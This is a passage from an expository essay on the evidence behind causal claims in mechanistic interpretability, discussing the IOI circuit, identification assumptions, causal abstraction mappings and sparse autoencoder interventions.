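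These experiments are small, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group per question. They changed neurons only at the last token, and Yavuz confirmed few of the subsets by having the model write out its answer. The subset sizes are also a poor guide to larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

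### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, each needing stronger evidence than the one before. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to interpretability in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The IOI circuit provides an example of each.

| Level | Question | Claim about the IOI circuit |
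|---|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B occur together? | The more attention a name mover head gives "Mary", the more its output favours "Mary" |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Ablating the circuit's heads lowers the average logit difference |
| Counterfactual | Would B have been different in this case if A had been different? | The model would have written "John" in this sentence if the S-inhibition heads had not signalled that "John" was repeated |

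Researchers can support the association by observing ordinary runs of the model. To support the claim about intervention, they have to change the heads and average the results over many prompts. The counterfactual claim concerns a single answer. Joshi and colleagues classify the usual evidence for a circuit as interventional, although researchers often use it to support a counterfactual explanation.

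Average accuracy after an ablation doesn't show which answers changed. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly, and only 50 after an ablation. The ablation might have made 40 correct answers wrong and changed nothing else, or it might have made 50 correct answers wrong and corrected all ten of the original mistakes. The average is the same in both cases, but the chance that a given correct answer was lost is 44% in the first and 56% in the second. Even if we knew which case applied, we couldn't tell from the percentage whether the model would have lost its correct answer to a particular prompt.

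Doctors cannot both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated, which makes it very hard to know what the treatment changed. Interpretability researchers can run the same prompt with and without a change and compare the answers. Joshi and colleagues accept that such a test can show what a specific change would have done on one run, but they still regard most counterfactual claims as hard to verify.

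The remaining difficulty is translating the explanation into an experiment. Researchers can test the claim "If these 18 activations had been zero, the model would have answered 'Simba'". But the claim "If the model had not recognised the film, it would have answered 'Simba'" does not specify what the activations would have been. Researchers could represent not recognising the film by setting them to zero, averaging them or copying them from another riddle, and these choices may produce different answers. Researchers who report one of these experiments as if it tested the second claim are assuming that they chose the right replacement.

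### What identification requires

To identify a causal explanation, researchers need data and assumptions that together rule out its rivals. If every IOI sentence begins "When Mary and John" and has John as the giver, researchers cannot distinguish "copy the first name" from "copy the name that is not repeated", however many sentences they use, because both rules give "Mary". They can distinguish the rules by adding a few sentences that begin "When John and Mary", with John still as the giver, because the first rule then gives "John" and the second still gives "Mary".

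Joshi and colleagues illustrate the same point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, so a researcher needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method cannot learn to separate them.

They recommend that researchers specify the quantity they want to know, the changes they can make to the model, and the explanations that those changes cannot distinguish. In the Goodfire demonstration, the quantity is the change in the probability of "Scar" on one riddle, and the change to the model is removing 18 neurons. The neurons may identify the film, help with the second step, or provide a constant signal that the model needs for many answers, and removing them cannot distinguish these explanations.

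More prompts can resolve some of these ambiguities, but resolving others requires assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues, with examples for several methods, that researchers often leave these assumptions unstated and report a successful test instead.

| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption that this evidence does not test |
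|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the logit difference | The circuit contains every causal route, and the patch does not open a new one |
| Steering with a learned feature | Activating the feature changes the behaviour | The feature is a basic unit of the model, and not one of many possible ways to divide its activations |
| Matching a model to an algorithm | Swaps in the model have the effect the algorithm predicts | The search found a match that was already there |
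| Ablating a neuron that seems to represent a concept | The behaviour changes, or does not | The neuron holds all the information about the concept, and the ablation removes it |

### An audit of interpretability papers

To find out how common this omission is, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, including the IOI study and the one that introduced ACDC. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five supported a causal claim with a score such as faithfulness without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three did so in part. The other two, including Makelov and colleagues' study of the subspace-patching illusion, were mainly about the failures of existing methods.

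Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is in the field. They then had two coders independently classify 30 papers, and neither found a section on identification assumptions in any of them. But the coders saw only the title, abstract and publication details, and such a section would normally appear in the main text. The result for the original ten is stronger evidence because their main texts were searched.

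In the larger audit, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers also treated a score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could also mean that the categories are hard to apply.

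The audit can make authors look less careful than they were. Lin and Liu object that Wang and colleagues did not state the assumption that their IOI circuit includes every route. They also describe the IOI study as patching 10 heads, although the circuit has 26. Wang and colleagues did not list the assumption formally, but they tested for missing parts and reported that the circuit failed their hardest test, which gives readers more information than just stating the assumption would.

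### Is a disclosure rule fair to exploratory work?

Lin and Liu propose a rule for papers that make causal claims, modelled on economics, where researchers usually explain why their data can support such a claim. Under the rule, authors would:

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
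4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or describe a finding that would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu ask only for the assumptions that an experiment already needs, and they say researchers can avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language. They are answering the objection that researchers exploring a new method can't yet know all its assumptions.

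This exemption is less useful than it sounds. "Removing these neurons changed the answer" is already a causal statement, and researchers can support it with the experiment, a suitable control and few further assumptions. The rule is more reasonable if it applies to the next step, from "these neurons affected the answer" to "this is how the model found the answer".

A short statement could be enough for exploratory work. For example, Goodfire's researchers could have written that they removed 18 neurons on one riddle and had not tested smaller groups or values from other riddles. The fourth requirement is also flexible, because authors can describe a finding that would count against an assumption without running another experiment. A numbered section makes more sense for a paper that claims to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour.

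Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might copy standard lists of assumptions into every paper. Reviewers could discourage this by asking how each assumption applies to the experiment. Readers would usually learn more from a specific test of even one assumption than from a long list.

### Matching the model's steps

Philosophers of science have also asked what makes a description an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a neural network's internal computations already contain an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations at each layer for a stated range of inputs.

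This is close to what other researchers call mechanistic faithfulness, and it is more demanding than scores that compare only outputs. For IOI, an explanation in which the model finds the repeated name and removes it should predict not just the answer "Mary" but also which layers contain the information that "John" is repeated, and what later layers do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be precise enough to run as a program, with steps that researchers can locate in the model.

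Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect an explanation to be compressed as well as matching the model's steps, meaning that it uses regularities in the model's behaviour to describe that behaviour briefly. A complete list of the model's calculations would match the steps perfectly, but it would have millions of entries and nobody would understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression alone does not produce understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

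They also argue that each model has a single ideal explanation for researchers to aim at. This is hard to apply in practice, because Méloux and colleagues found thousands of valid interpretations for one tiny network. Even with a single candidate, researchers need a way to decide whether "the repeated name is John" matches a list of 768 numbers.

### Causal abstraction and flexible mappings

Causal abstraction is a way to compare a simple algorithm with a model's internal computation. Researchers propose a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the model's internal states. They then replace a variable's value with the one it takes on another input, make the corresponding swap in the model, and check whether the two outputs agree. If they agree for every such swap, the algorithm is an abstraction of the model.

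The result depends on which mappings researchers allow. Consider a small network that stores its two inputs, h₁ = A and h₂ = B, and outputs |h₁ − h₂|. The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. We can test whether it uses a different algorithm for the same task:

P = A or B, Q = A and B, output = P and not Q.

The network never computes P or Q, but we can still build a mapping by choosing a hidden state for every combination of the two.

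| P | Q | Algorithm's output | Hidden state we choose | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (2, 2) | 0 |

In the run with both inputs at 1, P and Q are both 1. If we replace P with its value from the run with both inputs at 0, we get P = 0 and Q = 1, a combination that no input produces. The mapping puts the network in state (2, 2), where it outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also succeeds, so the wrong algorithm gets a perfect score, but only because we chose states with the outputs we needed.

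We can use the same trick for any algorithm that gives the right answers, under two assumptions. The model's state must be different for every input, so that the mapping can recover the value of any variable. Enough states must also lead to each output, counting states that ordinary inputs never produce. A large model could plausibly meet both conditions, because its states are long lists of continuous numbers. If it does, a perfect score with an unrestricted mapping is not evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

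The usual reply is to restrict the mapping. Suppose we require each variable to correspond to a direction, or a set of directions, as DAS does. Two swaps show that P then fails:

1. Start from (0, 0) and copy P from (0, 1). P changes from 0 to 1, so the output should change from 0 to 1.
2. Start from (1, 1) and copy P from (1, 0). P is 1 in both runs, so the output should stay at 0.

In both cases the two inputs differ by one unit of h₂, but with opposite signs. A swap along fixed directions therefore changes h₁ − h₂ by amounts that differ only in sign. Both runs start with h₁ − h₂ = 0, so the network must give the same output after either swap. It cannot give 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the restricted mapping correctly rejects the algorithm.

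Restricting the mapping introduces an assumption about how the model stores information. If a model represents a variable in a more complicated way, a test that allows only directions could reject the right algorithm. Researchers can support their choice by testing the mapping on new inputs. They can also repeat the search on a model with random weights. If the algorithm fits the random model equally well, its score is weak evidence of what the trained model learned.

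Even a simple mapping can lead to an intervention that uses a hidden pathway, so this restriction solves only part of the problem.

### Successful interventions and natural computation

On the interventionist view in philosophy, associated with James Woodward, an explanation should let us answer what-if questions and should specify the range of changes over which the answers hold. The explanation for IOI correctly predicts that the model will make more mistakes if both names appear twice. It is less successful at predicting what the isolated circuit will do on those sentences, so its range is narrower than its diagram suggests. For the Goodfire demonstration, the tested range is one riddle and the removal of one group of neurons.

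An explanation that covers only a few situations can still be useful if it is clear which ones they are. Someone who wants to control a model may only need to know what a particular change will do. But predicting the effect of a change correctly does not always reveal how the unchanged model works.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, uses Makelov and colleagues' subspace-patching illusion as a counterexample. In this illusion, patching a direction changes the model's answer by a route that the model did not use before. The result correctly shows the effect of changing the direction, but it is misleading if used to explain how the model normally completes the task.

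The survey also warns about the opposite mistake, in which redundant pathways hide the effect of ablating a feature that the model uses. Whether a component seems necessary or sufficient therefore depends on which interventions and contexts researchers test.

Some errors come from the way researchers edit learned features. A sparse autoencoder only approximates an activation, so replacing the activation with an edited approximation makes two changes at once. Suppose an activation is 10 along some direction and the autoencoder's approximation is 8, of which one feature contributes 3. If researchers remove the feature and insert the new approximation, the activation falls to 5. Only 3 of the lost 5 units come from the feature, and the other 2 come from the approximation error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error and changing only the feature's contribution:

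new activation = old activation + change in the feature's contribution = 10 − 3 = 7.

This isolates the effect of the feature, but the new activation may still be one that the model would never produce naturally.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's role in a mechanism. They consider it weak if researchers show only that features are active together, or that the behaviour changed in an experiment without proper controls. It is moderate if a targeted intervention has the predicted effect. It is stronger if researchers change the meaning of the input in a controlled way, account for approximation errors, and test alternative pathways or the proposed connections between features.

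By a similar standard, the Goodfire demonstration is moderate evidence that the 18 neurons help the model answer the riddle. A content-matched control could strengthen that evidence, especially if activations from a riddle about *Hamlet* pushed the model towards that riddle's answer.
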